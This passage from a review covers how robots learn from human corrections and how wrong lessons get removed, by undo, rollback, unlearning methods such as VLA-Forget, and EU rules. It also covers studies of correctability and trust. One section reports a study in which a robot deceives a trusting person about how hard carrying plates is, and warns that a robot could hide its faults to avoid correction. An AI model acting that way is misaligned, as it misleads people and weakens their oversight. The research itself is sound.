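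The arm started each trial with random weights, so participants did have to correct faults. But it kept nothing it had learned between trials, so nobody had to repair a lesson from an earlier session. The third task, keeping the cup upright and away from every object, was outside the preferences StROL had trained for. The averages combine all three tasks, so they don't show how much harder this one was to teach.

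A stronger adjustment would tolerate worse pushes, but Mehta and colleagues warn that it could also prevent people from teaching the robot anything unusual. It would pull an owner's odd but genuine preference towards a common one, and pushing again would not help much. They suggest the robot could estimate how skilled the person is and adjust less for a good teacher.

### Reversing the last action

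Some robots treat negative feedback as a request to undo their last action. Thomaz (2006) argues in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that praise has one clear meaning, while scolding means both that the last action was wrong and that the next one should correct it. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first meaning of scolding.

Thomaz tested this with a computer game in which people train a simulated cook, Sophie, to bake a cake. In the modified version, when the feedback is negative enough, Sophie reverses her last action if she can. She puts down what she just picked up or goes back the way she came. Some actions, such as using one ingredient on another, can't be reversed.

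Ninety-seven people without expertise in machine learning trained one version or the other over the internet. The version with undo failed less often, both during training (t(96) = −3.77, p < 0.001) and before its first success (t(96) = −3.70, p < 0.001). If the two groups were about the same size, each difference is roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. There is little evidence that training with undo was shorter. Thomaz describes a nearly significant reduction in the number of actions needed (t(96) = −1.32, p = 0.09), but that p-value is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.19.

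After a scolding, Sophie undoes her action, but the scolding still lowers the action's value, as it would in the ordinary version. This is sensible if the scolding was justified. If the person scolded her by mistake, she puts the flour down and becomes less likely to pick it up again, and only later rewards can reverse that effect.

*Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal) later reported work on both the game and a physical robot. In the thesis, the robot Leonardo shows its teacher what it has learned and waits for a response. If the teacher says "not quite", Leonardo expects them to guide it through the rest of the task, then stores the completed attempt as a new example. This lets the teacher turn a failed attempt into a good example without starting over.

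### Taking back an instruction

Speech lets people retract a lesson more precisely. Thierauf and colleagues built a system for robots that learn tasks as lists of steps. Someone teaching a robot to fetch a block might say "approach the Beta desk" and then "actually, approach the Alpha desk". The system removes the wrong step before saving the list. A simpler system would store the wrong trip, its cancellation and the right trip, and repeat all three every time. Because each step is a separate entry, deleting one doesn't change the others, whereas a push can change several weights at once.

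The system recognises a correction by phrases such as "actually", "sorry" and "I mean", and checks that the new instruction resembles the previous one. It won't detect a correction that lacks these cues.

If the robot has already started, it may also have to undo changes to the world. In one demonstration, a robot arm had put soda on a plate for a meal of soda, fries and chicken when the operator asked for peaches, cereal and milk instead. The robot describes the world as a set of facts, such as "the soda is on the plate", and compares them with those the new goal requires. It found that the soda was in the way, took it off the plate, and then prepared the new meal. In another demonstration, the operator asked for fries instead of grapes when only the peanut butter was on the plate. The robot left it there because both meals included peanut butter.

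To check whether people interpret corrections the way the system does, Thierauf and colleagues showed 30 people pictures with written instructions and asked them to click where the instructions led. The system received the same instructions and a description of each picture. People agreed with it in 997 of 1,080 decisions. Agreement was 97% when a correction named a new destination, but it was lowest, at 79%, for relative movements, such as "move down" followed by "move up instead". The system would undo the first movement by returning to the starting point before moving up, but the wording also allows someone to move up from wherever they are.

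The method assumes that the robot can reverse its actions, but Thierauf and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't unbreak an object or take back what it has told someone. They also leave open what a robot should learn if a correction during teaching forces it to undo some of its actions. It should usually forget both the mistake and the steps that undid it, but if it misunderstands which action had which effect, it may delete a step that the task needs.

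A spoken command could also let people delete changes to the weights, which they otherwise have no way to do. If someone said "ignore that last push", a robot that kept a list of its updates could subtract the ones the push caused. One push can cause many updates, so the robot would have to work out when the push began and ended. The command would also remove the deliberate part of the lesson along with the accidental part, so someone who wanted to keep the lower path and undo only the tilt would have to say so.

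## Can a wrong lesson be removed from a neural network?

A robot that adjusts a few weights can subtract a recorded update. Developers could record every update to a neural network too, but subtracting one would not give them the network they would have had without it.

Each training step depends on where the earlier steps left the parameters. A simple network might have one parameter, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards whatever value each example favours. A bad takeover that favours 1.0 raises the parameter by 0.5. A good example that favours 0.4 then moves it from 0.5 to 0.45. Subtracting the recorded 0.5 leaves −0.05, but the parameter would be 0.2 if the bad takeover had never been in the data.

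Each step of VLA training averages many examples, and training repeats each example many times, so one takeover contributes a little to many steps. Many of the parameters the takeover changes also help the robot grasp, carry and pour. Developers therefore have to choose between remedies that each have drawbacks.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A saved version from before the mistake | Every good lesson since then |
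| Retraining without the bad data | The other recordings, and knowledge of which ones are bad | Computing time |
| Removing an adapter | A separate adapter that holds the lesson | Everything else in that adapter |
| Counter-training | New examples of the right behaviour | Other skills |
| Unlearning | Examples of what to forget and what to keep | Some accuracy on other skills |

### Going back to an earlier version

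Suppose developers retrain a robot every week and save each version. In week 3, a clumsy takeover teaches it to tip mugs, and somebody notices in week 6. Restoring the week 2 version removes the lesson completely, along with everything useful the robot has learned since.

If the developers kept the recordings, they can retrain the week 2 version on all of them except the bad takeover. But the robot was already tipping mugs in the recordings from weeks 4 to 6. HG-DAgger would ignore the steps where the robot does this on its own, but a method that also learns from the robot's uncorrected steps would teach the tipping again, so the developers would have to search the later recordings as well.

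Retraining is exact in the sense that the new network has never learned from the data the developers left out. Retraining a VLA from scratch is rarely practical. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) call periodic retraining on all the data a robot has accumulated computationally prohibitive. Retraining from a version saved just before the mistake is a much smaller job.

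Adapters make rollback more selective. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers train while the original ones stay frozen. In the common type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the robot uses

adapted matrix = W + BA

where W is a frozen matrix of parameters, and B and A are two narrow matrices. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together contain 128,000. Deleting them restores W exactly.

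Developers could give each task its own adapter. Deleting the one for mugs would then leave laundry folding intact, but it would also delete the good lessons about mugs. A separate adapter for each week of corrections would allow more precise deletion, but if the developers trained week 4's adapter with week 3's in place, week 4's may not work properly once week 3's is deleted. Bahety and colleagues store separate cost functions alongside a VLA, which would let an engineer delete one lesson without changing the others.

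### Finding the recordings to leave out

All of this assumes that someone knows which recorded demonstration caused the problem. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) traces a policy's successes and failures to individual demonstrations using influence functions. These estimate, without retraining the network, how its output would change if one training example were given slightly more weight.

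The developers first let the robot attempt the task several times. For each action it took, the method estimates how much a given demonstration made that action more likely:

influence on an action = −(gradient of the action's log-probability) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the demonstration's training loss)

The gradients show how each quantity changes with the parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss, so it accounts for how strongly the rest of the data limits changes to the parameters. The method adds up these influences over each run, counts the total as positive if the run succeeded and negative if it failed, and averages over the runs. If a demonstration raised the likelihood of the actions in a failed run by 0.20 and of those in a successful run by 0.05, its score is (−0.20 + 0.05) / 2, or −0.075. Because the score is negative, removing the demonstration should help.

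One test closely resembles an unintended lesson. A Franka arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls more often had a white background. The policy learned to use the background as a cue. In front of a white one, it often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the top book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 runs. After the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations using their scores and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84%.

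Every demonstration in the data had completed its task, so nobody could have found the harmful ones by looking for failures. A larger network didn't solve the problem. When Agia and colleagues trained the VLA π0 on two other tasks, it also did better with the data they had selected, even though they had calculated the scores for a smaller policy. Reusing scores from a smaller policy saves computing, because scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much computing as training the policy.

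Deleting data can make a policy worse, as removing almost any demonstration did on one simulated task. The method also scores each demonstration separately, so it can miss the effect of removing several that support one another.

CUPID scores whole demonstrations, but each score is a sum over individual steps, so developers could in principle score just the 30 steps of a takeover. They would have to define success carefully, because the takeover that taught the robot to tip mugs would look helpful in test runs with empty mugs.

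### Training over the mistake

Counter-training leaves the bad recording in place and adds examples of the right behaviour. People do this when they keep taking over from the robot until it improves. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on one thing erases other things it has learned.

Zhu and colleagues trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 on five single-arm tasks in turn. They tested it on real robot arms, scoring each task from 0 to 100 with partial credit for unfinished attempts. After training on the fifth task, the robot scored 85 on it but only 20, 0, 20 and 32 on the first four.

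Mixing in old recordings, known as experience replay, prevented nearly all of this. With replay, final scores ranged from 95 to 100. Keeping 2% of the old demonstrations was enough to maintain earlier skills on average, provided they were used in training often enough. When only one training batch in twenty came from old data, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 21 points.

Replay preserves what the robot learned from its stored recordings, including mistakes. If a recording of a bad takeover stays in the store, the robot will keep learning the lesson that the new examples are meant to replace, so developers need to remove that recording before counter-training begins.

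The type of training also matters. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when VLAs learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, even without replay, but catastrophic forgetting when they learned by supervised fine-tuning instead. Supervised fine-tuning, which includes copying takeovers, makes the recorded actions more likely no matter how improbable they were under the original policy, and this can pull the network far from where it started.

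A network may retain much of what produced a behaviour even after the behaviour disappears. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested this in simulation with π0. The researchers trained the VLA on one task and then on another, which reduced its success on the first. Starting with the part that processes images and language as it stood after the second task, they retrained the VLA on the first task's original data. It regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the training steps it had first needed. A small network without pretraining needed 33% to 187%.

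Some of that speed may come from practice on similar tasks rather than memory of the old one. Fast relearning is still a reason for caution about wrong lessons, because a robot that has stopped tipping mugs might start again after far fewer bad examples than it took to teach the habit.

### Unlearning with VLA-Forget

Unlearning is meant to remove a behaviour directly. The simplest method, gradient ascent, increases the training loss on the unwanted actions, which makes them less likely. This loss has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point, and it can ruin other skills that use the same parameters.

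Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, try to limit the damage to other behaviour. Their example is a robot that is told to pick up a blue cup but grasps a red one. They divide the data into a forget set of unwanted behaviour, a retain set of behaviour to keep, and a boundary set of situations that look or sound like those in the forget set but where the robot's behaviour should not change. For a robot that tips mugs while carrying them, the boundary set might include pouring, where tipping is correct.

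Training then minimises

total loss = retain loss + a × perception loss − b × forget loss − c × mismatch loss

where a, b and c set the importance of each part:

- The retain loss rises if the network gets worse at predicting the actions in the retain set, or if its predictions there move away from those of the original network.
- The perception loss rises if the network's internal representation of retain and boundary images changes.
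- The forget loss is the error in predicting the unwanted actions. The minus sign means that training increases it, as in gradient ascent.
- The mismatch loss is the KL divergence between the new and old predictions on the forget set. Training increases this too, so that the network doesn't stay close to its old response.

The aims of forgetting and retaining often conflict. When the gradient for forgetting opposes the gradient for retaining, the software removes the opposing component before changing any parameters.

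The method changes OpenVLA, an open VLA with seven billion parameters, in three stages that follow the path from image to action. The first stage changes the visual encoder, which turns the image into numbers, to weaken whatever visual cue triggers the behaviour. The second breaks the link between the cue and the instruction by changing the projector, which converts those numbers into a form the language model can use. The third changes the upper layers of the language model, which produces the actions.

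In each stage, the method selects only a few layers. For the visual encoder and projector, it favours layers where the forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient. For the language model, it picks layers where the forget gradient is largest relative to the retain gradient, and adds more layers if the behaviour persists. All the changes go into LoRA adapters, so developers can roll them back if the unlearning goes wrong.

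Ranjan and Polyzou tested the method on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recordings from real robots. NPO in the table is a 2024 method that treats the unwanted outputs as rejected choices.

| Measure | Gradient ascent | NPO | VLA-Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget score: error on the unwanted actions (higher is better) | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Retain score: how well it predicts the actions to keep (higher is better) | 60 | 88 | 91 |
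| Drop in accuracy on the forget set (higher is better) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Drop in accuracy on the retain set (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Task success, % (higher is better) | 40 | 74 | 78 |
| Safety violations, % (lower is better) | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The first four measures compare the network's predictions with recorded actions. Task success comes from running the policy. The last row shows how often the policy still did something forbidden when an instruction prompted it to.

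Gradient ascent removed the behaviour as thoroughly as VLA-Forget, but left a robot that failed most of its tasks. VLA-Forget's advantage over NPO is much smaller. Its four-point lead in task success is modest, because results typically varied by one to three points between repetitions.

The forget score is hard to interpret. The paper defines it as a cross-entropy, a kind of error with no upper limit, but gives values such as 93 without explaining the scale. The drops in accuracy are clearer, and they are considerable. VLA-Forget lost 21 percentage points of accuracy on the behaviours it was supposed to keep. The success rate after unlearning was 78%, but the comparison leaves out the original policy's rate, so it's unclear how far it fell.

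Developers can adjust the learning rate to favor either forgetting or task success. At a tenth of the standard rate, task success rose to 80%, but the forget score fell to 87 and safety violations rose to 11%. At ten times the standard rate, the forget score reached 96, but task success fell to 62%.

Treating only the projector and the language model gave a forget score of 92 and a task success rate of 77%, almost the same as treating all three parts. The visual stage therefore contributed little here, though it might matter more for a behaviour that depends on a particular object.

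### When the old behaviour comes back

Forgotten behaviour can return when engineers compress the network. One compression method, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory on the robot's computer but rounds the values. Suppose unlearning moved a parameter from 0.52 to 0.47. If the compressed network can store only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.5, which erases the change.

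When the parameters were compressed to 4 bits, gradient ascent's forget score fell from 93 to 80 and its safety violations rose from 5% to 16%. VLA-Forget's score fell to 88 and its violations rose to 8%. The unlearning mostly survived, but developers who check only the uncompressed network would overestimate the robot's safety.

Ranjan and Polyzou state that their method is approximate and does not provide certified erasure, which would require proof that the network behaves like one that never trained on the forgotten data. They also leave open whether the method removes the underlying knowledge or mainly stops the robot from acting on it. If the lesson is only suppressed, it could return during the next round of training, as the rapid relearning in π0 suggests. Repeated unlearning may also gradually damage the policy, which is a serious drawback for a household robot whose owner keeps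 finding new mistakes.

### Suppressing patterns inside the network

VLA-Forget works from examples of what the robot should stop doing. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) look for patterns inside the network that accompany the unwanted behaviour. They study what they call state hallucination, in which a robot carries on as though something had happened when it hadn't. For example, a robot closes its gripper in empty air, moves to a plate and opens the gripper to release an object it never held.

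They first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the VLA's internal activity down into 4,096 patterns, of which at most 100 are active at once for each part of the image. The researchers call these patterns sparse features, but unlike the features of an objective, no engineer chose them. For each pattern, they calculate

hallucination score = activity in hallucinated failures − ½ × (activity in clean successes + activity in other failures)

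Including the other failures keeps the method from selecting patterns that are active whenever anything goes wrong. The calculation also separates regions of the image, such as the gripper and the target object, so it can find a pattern that matters in only one of them.

The researchers use this score and two related comparisons to pick the five combinations of pattern and region most closely tied to hallucination and the five most closely tied to success. They then train a LoRA adapter to weaken the first group during hallucinated failures and strengthen the second during successes. The autoencoder stays fixed and only measures the activity.

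They tested the method on simulated pick-and-place tasks.

| | Original policy | Gradient ascent | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA: runs with a hallucination | 70.0% | 84.0% | 44.0% |
| OpenVLA: task success | 26.0% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| π0.5: runs with a hallucination | 40.0% | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| π0.5: task success | 41.9% | 4.8% | 54.3% |

Gradient ascent made the hallucinations more common and left the robot almost unable to do the tasks. This supports the VLA-Forget study's finding that simply running training backwards is a poor way to correct a robot.

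The new method preserved an average of 89% of what had gone right before, counting both successful tasks and individual steps without a hallucination, and turned 40% of failed tasks into successes. In 50 runs with a real Franka arm, clean successes rose by 20 percentage points and hallucinated failures fell by 22. But hallucinations remained common in simulation. Lee and colleagues compared their method only with the original policy and gradient ascent, so it's unclear whether it would do better than VLA-Forget.

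### From a chosen behaviour to a human correction

Both unlearning methods remove behaviours that the researchers chose in advance and could illustrate with many examples. Neither study tested its method on a lesson learned from a human correction.

A wrong lesson would be harder to unlearn when it comes from the same few seconds of a correction as the right one, as when a person lowers a mug but also tips it. If an engineer puts the whole takeover into the forget set, the robot may also forget to carry the mug low. The engineer should instead collect runs in which the robot tips the mug, and balance them with runs in which it carries a mug low and level. If the robot has only ever carried the mug low while tipping it, a person will have to demonstrate carrying it low and level.

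Sparse features might help here if one pattern appeared with the tilt and another with the height. The network may not separate the two cleanly, especially if it learned both from the same recordings.

A convincing test would train two copies of a policy on the same data, except that only one copy's data would include the flawed takeover. The researchers would then apply unlearning to that copy and check whether it behaves like the other. This comparison would measure how much of the correction's effect had been removed, whereas a drop in tipping alone could also come from general damage to the policy. The researchers would also need to compress the unlearned copy and train it further to see whether the lesson returns.

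### What European law will require

Manufacturers who sell learning robots in Europe will soon have legal duties concerning what those robots can become. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive. It applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the international law firm Gowling WLG. Machines on the market before that date can stay on sale, according to Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian news article about robot mowers.

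The regulation covers machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning it continues to change through machine learning. Gowling WLG explains that manufacturers must design such a machine to stay within defined limits however its behaviour develops. For example, Heute says that a mower that learns while it works must not start mowing the pavement as well.

Limits like these restrict how much harm a wrong lesson can do, but they don't remove the lesson. A kitchen arm that has learned to tip mugs could still pour coffee over a laptop while staying within its permitted space and speed.

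The rules on software records are more directly useful for undoing a wrong lesson. According to *EU-Maschinenverordnung 2023/1230*, from the German specialist publisher Haufe, a machine must be able to show which installed software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to its software or configuration. A dated record of each new version would help an engineer decide how far to roll a robot back. It is less clear whether a change the robot learns from a push on its arm counts as a change to its software.

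More detailed rules may take some time. A 2026 amendment removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a critical commentary from Social Europe. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules.

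## Can people see what the robot has learned, and does being able to correct it earn their trust?

Somebody has to notice a wrong lesson before anyone can undo it, and the robot may move correctly for a long time before the lesson shows in its behavior.

In the earlier worked example, a clumsy push left the robot with a weight of 0.30 for the table and 0.85 for keeping the cup upright, when the person wanted 0.30 and 1.0. Suppose the robot now works in two rooms, and in each it could tip the cup to pass closer to the table. Tipping lowers the cup feature by 0.3 in both rooms, and raises the table feature by 0.6 in the first room and 0.9 in the second.

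| Change in score from tipping the cup | Correct cup weight (1.0) | Wrong cup weight (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| First room | 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12 | 0.18 − 0.255 = −0.075 |
| Second room | 0.27 − 0.30 = −0.03 | 0.27 − 0.255 = +0.015 |

In the first room, the robot keeps the cup upright with either weight, so the person has nothing to notice. In the second room, the wrong weight makes it tip the cup. By then the person may have forgotten the push, or someone else may be holding out the cup.

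### Replays and questions

The simplest way to show a person what the robot has learned is to replay its new plan and ask whether it looks right, but a replay in the first room would look fine even if the robot had learned an unintended lesson. A robot that kept its weights from before the correction could instead search for a scene where the old and new weights lead to different movements, and show the person both movements.

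Some robots learn by showing a person two movements and asking which is better. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) points out that people also treat such questions as clues to what the robot doesn't know. Suppose a robot has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question for the robot might compare a low path that ends at the stack with a high one that misses it. Someone watching could easily conclude that the robot is still unsure where the dishes go. If both paths end at the stack, the person can see that the robot is unsure only about the height.

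Their method summarises what the robot has learned as the average value of each feature in the movements it would now choose, together with how much that value varies. In the dishes example, the distance from the stack might average 0 with no variation, and the height 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The robot then picks the question with the highest

value = information gained from the answer + λ × probability the person would give to the correct summary

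The number λ sets how much weight the robot gives to being understood. Its early questions mostly gather information. As it has less left to learn from the answers, its questions increasingly reveal what it has learned.

Ten people taught a real Fetch arm to stack dishes, mark targets and sort objects by answering eight questions at a time. They rated these questions as more revealing than questions chosen only for information (F(1,78) = 27.81) and easier to answer (F(1,78) = 11.12, both p < 0.01). When the arm replayed what it had learned, their ratings of the result did not differ significantly between the two kinds of questions (p = 0.233). People felt better informed, but these ratings don't measure whether their beliefs about the robot were correct.

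This approach could expose a wrong lesson that ordinary questions would miss. A robot that is wrongly certain that tilt doesn't matter has no reason to ask about tilt. But if both paths it shows tip the cup, the person can see the fault. Choosing between the paths won't fix it, so the person would still have to correct the robot some other way.

### Screens, headsets and wristbands

A robot can also display what it has learned. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023), twelve people taught a Franka arm to assemble a small chair, moving the arm by hand when it went wrong. The robot learned with HG-DAgger, but trained several networks on the same corrections instead of one. It measured its confidence in its next position by whether the networks agreed.

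Participants taught the robot in three conditions. In one, they could only watch it move. In another, a screen beside the arm marked its planned positions with green spheres where it was confident and red ones where it was unsure. In the third, a headset showed the positions in the room itself, and an inflatable wristband tightened when the arm approached a position the robot was unsure about.

| | Movement only | Screen | Headset and wristband |
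|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people misread which chair leg the robot was going for | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot's error after the corrections | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
| Trust, compared with movement only | | Higher (p < 0.05) | No significant difference |

A person who misreads what the robot is doing can teach it something unintended. In one case, the robot was reaching for the leftmost chair leg when the person "corrected" it towards the rightmost one, teaching a step that the robot wasn't attempting.

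The headset and wristband led to the most accurate learning but did not significantly increase trust. Some participants found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, so several preferred the screen, although others disliked looking away from the arm. Trust ratings may therefore partly reflect how pleasant a device is to use.

A green sphere means only that the networks agree. If a takeover taught all of them to tip the cup, the sphere would still be green. A display of positions also doesn't show why the robot chose them, so a person might approve a path without realising that the robot chose it because of the wrong feature. More detailed displays could help, but Habibian and colleagues cite evidence that denser information takes more mental effort to follow. They also note that when robots learn from fewer corrections, people get fewer chances to observe what the robots have learned.

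### Changing the scene to find the cause

When a neural network fails, the cause may be something a person would not suspect. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that crashes while fetching a glass mug because it has trained only with ceramic and metal ones. Its owner might instead blame the coffee table it crashed into.

Their method shows the person a counterfactual, meaning the same scene with something changed so that the robot succeeds. The person first demonstrates the right behaviour once. Software then changes the colour or shape of objects, or removes them, and runs the policy in each altered scene. It looks for

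the fewest changes for which |policy's action − person's action| < ε at every step

where ε is a small tolerance. If turning the mug from glass to ceramic is enough, the software shows the person the failure and the success together. It then asks whether the material ought to matter. If the person says no, the software makes copies of their demonstration with mugs of other materials and retrains the policy on them.

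The researchers tested this with 20 people on simulated tasks, including one in which an arm put objects in their places. Participants identified the cause of a failure significantly more often with counterfactuals than without them in every type of task (p < 0.001). In a pilot with five people who had no counterfactuals, nobody did better than chance. The researchers say participants answered first without the counterfactual and then with it, so some of the gain may come from a second look. When the changed property mattered to the task, people correctly said so 79% of the time.

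The failures came from unfamiliar objects and changed goals, not from earlier corrections, but the same search could also help identify a wrong lesson. For the policy that used a white background to decide how to pull out a book, changing only the background would reveal the cue, provided the background is on the software's list of things to change. Peng and colleagues assume that such a list exists and that an image editor can make each change realistically, which will be harder in a cluttered kitchen than in a simulation.

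All these methods also assume that the robot honestly shows what it has learned. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) works out what could happen if it doesn't. In its example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds, and each would rather the other carried the plates. Carrying takes the robot little effort, but the person doesn't know that. If the robot brings one plate when it could bring two, a trusting person infers that carrying is hard for it and brings two more. The robot then scores 2.8, compared with 2.4 if it had done all the work, while the person's score falls from 4 to 2. The person estimates the difficulty of carrying for the robot at 0.67, when it is really 0.2.

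This robot deceived the person without being programmed to, because it planned with a model of how they would interpret its actions. A robot rewarded for avoiding corrections might similarly favour replays that hide its faults, so it would be safer for engineers to keep the choice of what to show separate from that reward.

### Measuring correctability and trust

People may not believe a robot is easy to correct even when it is, and those who do believe it may still not trust the robot. A robot's actual correctability is how easily people can correct something it has wrongly learned. Researchers can measure this by the time and effort people spend on corrections, and by the error that remains in the robot's weights or movements afterward.

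Perceived correctability is how easy a person believes it is to correct what the robot has learned, so researchers have to measure it by asking people. The 2018 survey of people correcting a JACO2 arm included two questions about how easy undoing was, but the answers were inconsistent. Some software researchers ask people whether they agree that "the system correctly uses the information I enter". This is similar to asking about correctability, but someone could agree that their corrections have an effect and still not know how to reverse one.

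Trust is a person's attitude towards relying on the robot. Researchers usually measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "the system performs reliably", or by observing what people do, such as whether they let the robot carry a glass jar. Frequent interventions, which some researchers also take as a sign of distrust, are a poor measure for a learning robot because a person may step in to teach it. People in the shape-sorting study also corrected the capable robot earlier than the poor one.

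### Do people trust a system more if they can correct it?

Research on human teams suggests that people might trust a robot more if they can correct it. People trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input, and less if the leader asked for it and then ignored it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

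Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* that correcting software lowered trust in it. Their three later experiments, described in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), had more mixed results. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2021) found in *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* that trust in a robot rose after a correction.

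| Study | System | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018 | Software | Could modify an algorithm | More willing to use it |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Software, 153 people | Corrected detected faces, or only judged them | Correcting lowered trust |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, faces | Software, 107 people | The same | No significant difference in trust |
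| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, texts | Software, 144 and 94 people | Corrected the reasons for a decision, corrected only the decision, or gave no feedback | No significant difference in trust |
| Luo and colleagues, 2021 | Videos of a simulated robot, 252 people | Described the robot's mistake | Trust rose once the robot corrected itself |
| Habibian and colleagues, 2023 | Real robot, 12 people | Corrected the arm, with or without a display | The screen raised trust |

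Neither robot study compared trust in a robot that people could correct with trust in one that they could not.

In the 2020 experiment, participants checked 90 photographs in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. The researchers had drawn all the boxes beforehand. One group removed wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told this group that the software would learn from the changes, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The other group only said whether each photograph was right. Everyone saw 18 mistakes, but for some people accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, for others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%.

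People who corrected the boxes thought the software was less accurate (F(1,147) = 6.99) and trusted it less (F(1,147) = 7.61, both p < 0.01). The effect explained about 5% of the variation in trust and did not depend significantly on whether the software got better or worse. Those who saw it improve agreed more strongly that it used their input correctly than those who saw its accuracy stay constant (p < 0.05). So people's belief that their corrections worked could increase without a matching increase in trust.

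The two groups in that experiment differed in what they did and what they believed about the software. The researchers separated these two factors in the 2026 face experiment. Telling people that the software was learning from them made no significant difference. Drawing boxes made people judge the software's change over time more negatively (F(1,103) = 3.95, p < 0.05), but its effects on perceived accuracy and trust were not significant. The abstract nevertheless states that feedback lowered trust. Two of the four groups were participants from the 2020 experiment, so the newer result is not an independent test of the older one.

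The robot study has different weaknesses. Participants watched 10-second videos of a simulated arm serving water or picking up a gear. When it made a mistake, they said what was wrong and rated their trust, then rated it again after seeing the robot correct itself. On a five-point scale, average trust rose from 1.25–1.60, depending on the mistake, to 4.15–4.19 (p < 0.001 for each mistake). The published estimate is that trust returned to 73% of its initial level, but the initial level was a preset value, not a rating participants gave before the mistake.

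The tutorial had also suggested the ratings "distrust" and "completely distrust", apparently for failures, which could have exaggerated the rise in trust. Everyone saw the robot fail and then succeed, and no comparison group saw it succeed without a correction, so the second rating may reflect only that the robot had now done its job. The robot was also repairing only its current action, so the results don't show how people would react to a robot whose later behaviour changes as well.

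### Why the results differ

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. Someone who redraws a box spends longer on that photograph than on one the software got right. This fits the later finding that drawing boxes affected people's judgement but believing in the updates did not, though the experiments did not test memory directly. A robot's owner may remember spending ten seconds pushing its arm away from a laptop more clearly than twenty good deliveries.

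People may also care more about visible improvement than about control. That would explain why trust rose when the simulated robot turned a failure into a success within seconds. It doesn't explain the 2020 result, because participants clearly noticed when the software improved but did not trust it significantly more. Perhaps gradual improvement across different photographs is less convincing than seeing the same mistake corrected.

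The kind of correction may matter as well. Correcting a box that doesn't contain a face means fixing an obvious error. In the text experiments, software decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that had influenced it most. People can reasonably disagree about those words. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that changing them feels more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking, which would explain why trust did not fall. But the two tasks also differed in how much the software explained, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the kind of correction made the difference. Robots receive both kinds. Dropping a mug is an obvious error, while the right height for carrying one is partly a matter of taste.

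The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues measured willingness to use an algorithm, whereas participants in the face experiments judged how reliable the software was. A person can think poorly of a robot and still prefer it to an equally poor one that they can't correct. Participants in the face experiments also had to check every photograph, while most people correct a robot only when they want to.

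### When a correction only seems to work

In the 2026 face experiment, participants who had heard that the software was learning from them gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly, although it had used none.

In the text experiments, the researchers deliberately made the classifier wrongly treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of a history book. Participants could not change this, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 80%. All groups still thought it became more accurate, including the people who gave no feedback, so a sense of control can't be the only cause. People may have grown used to the classifier's reasoning and begun to find it more convincing.

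The robot videos could also have misled viewers. Every corrected clip ended in success, but Luo and colleagues report that the model that interpreted people's warnings avoided failure only 66.86% of the time. Viewers gave high trust ratings to a robot that, on this estimate, would still have failed in about a third of cases.

A learning robot can create a more convincing illusion because part of the correction works. If someone presses the cup down and the arm keeps it low from then on, they have good evidence that the robot learned what they meant, but no sign that it also learned to give less weight to tilt. The JACO2 participants who gave the learning robot higher ratings for understanding the task did not find it significantly more predictable.

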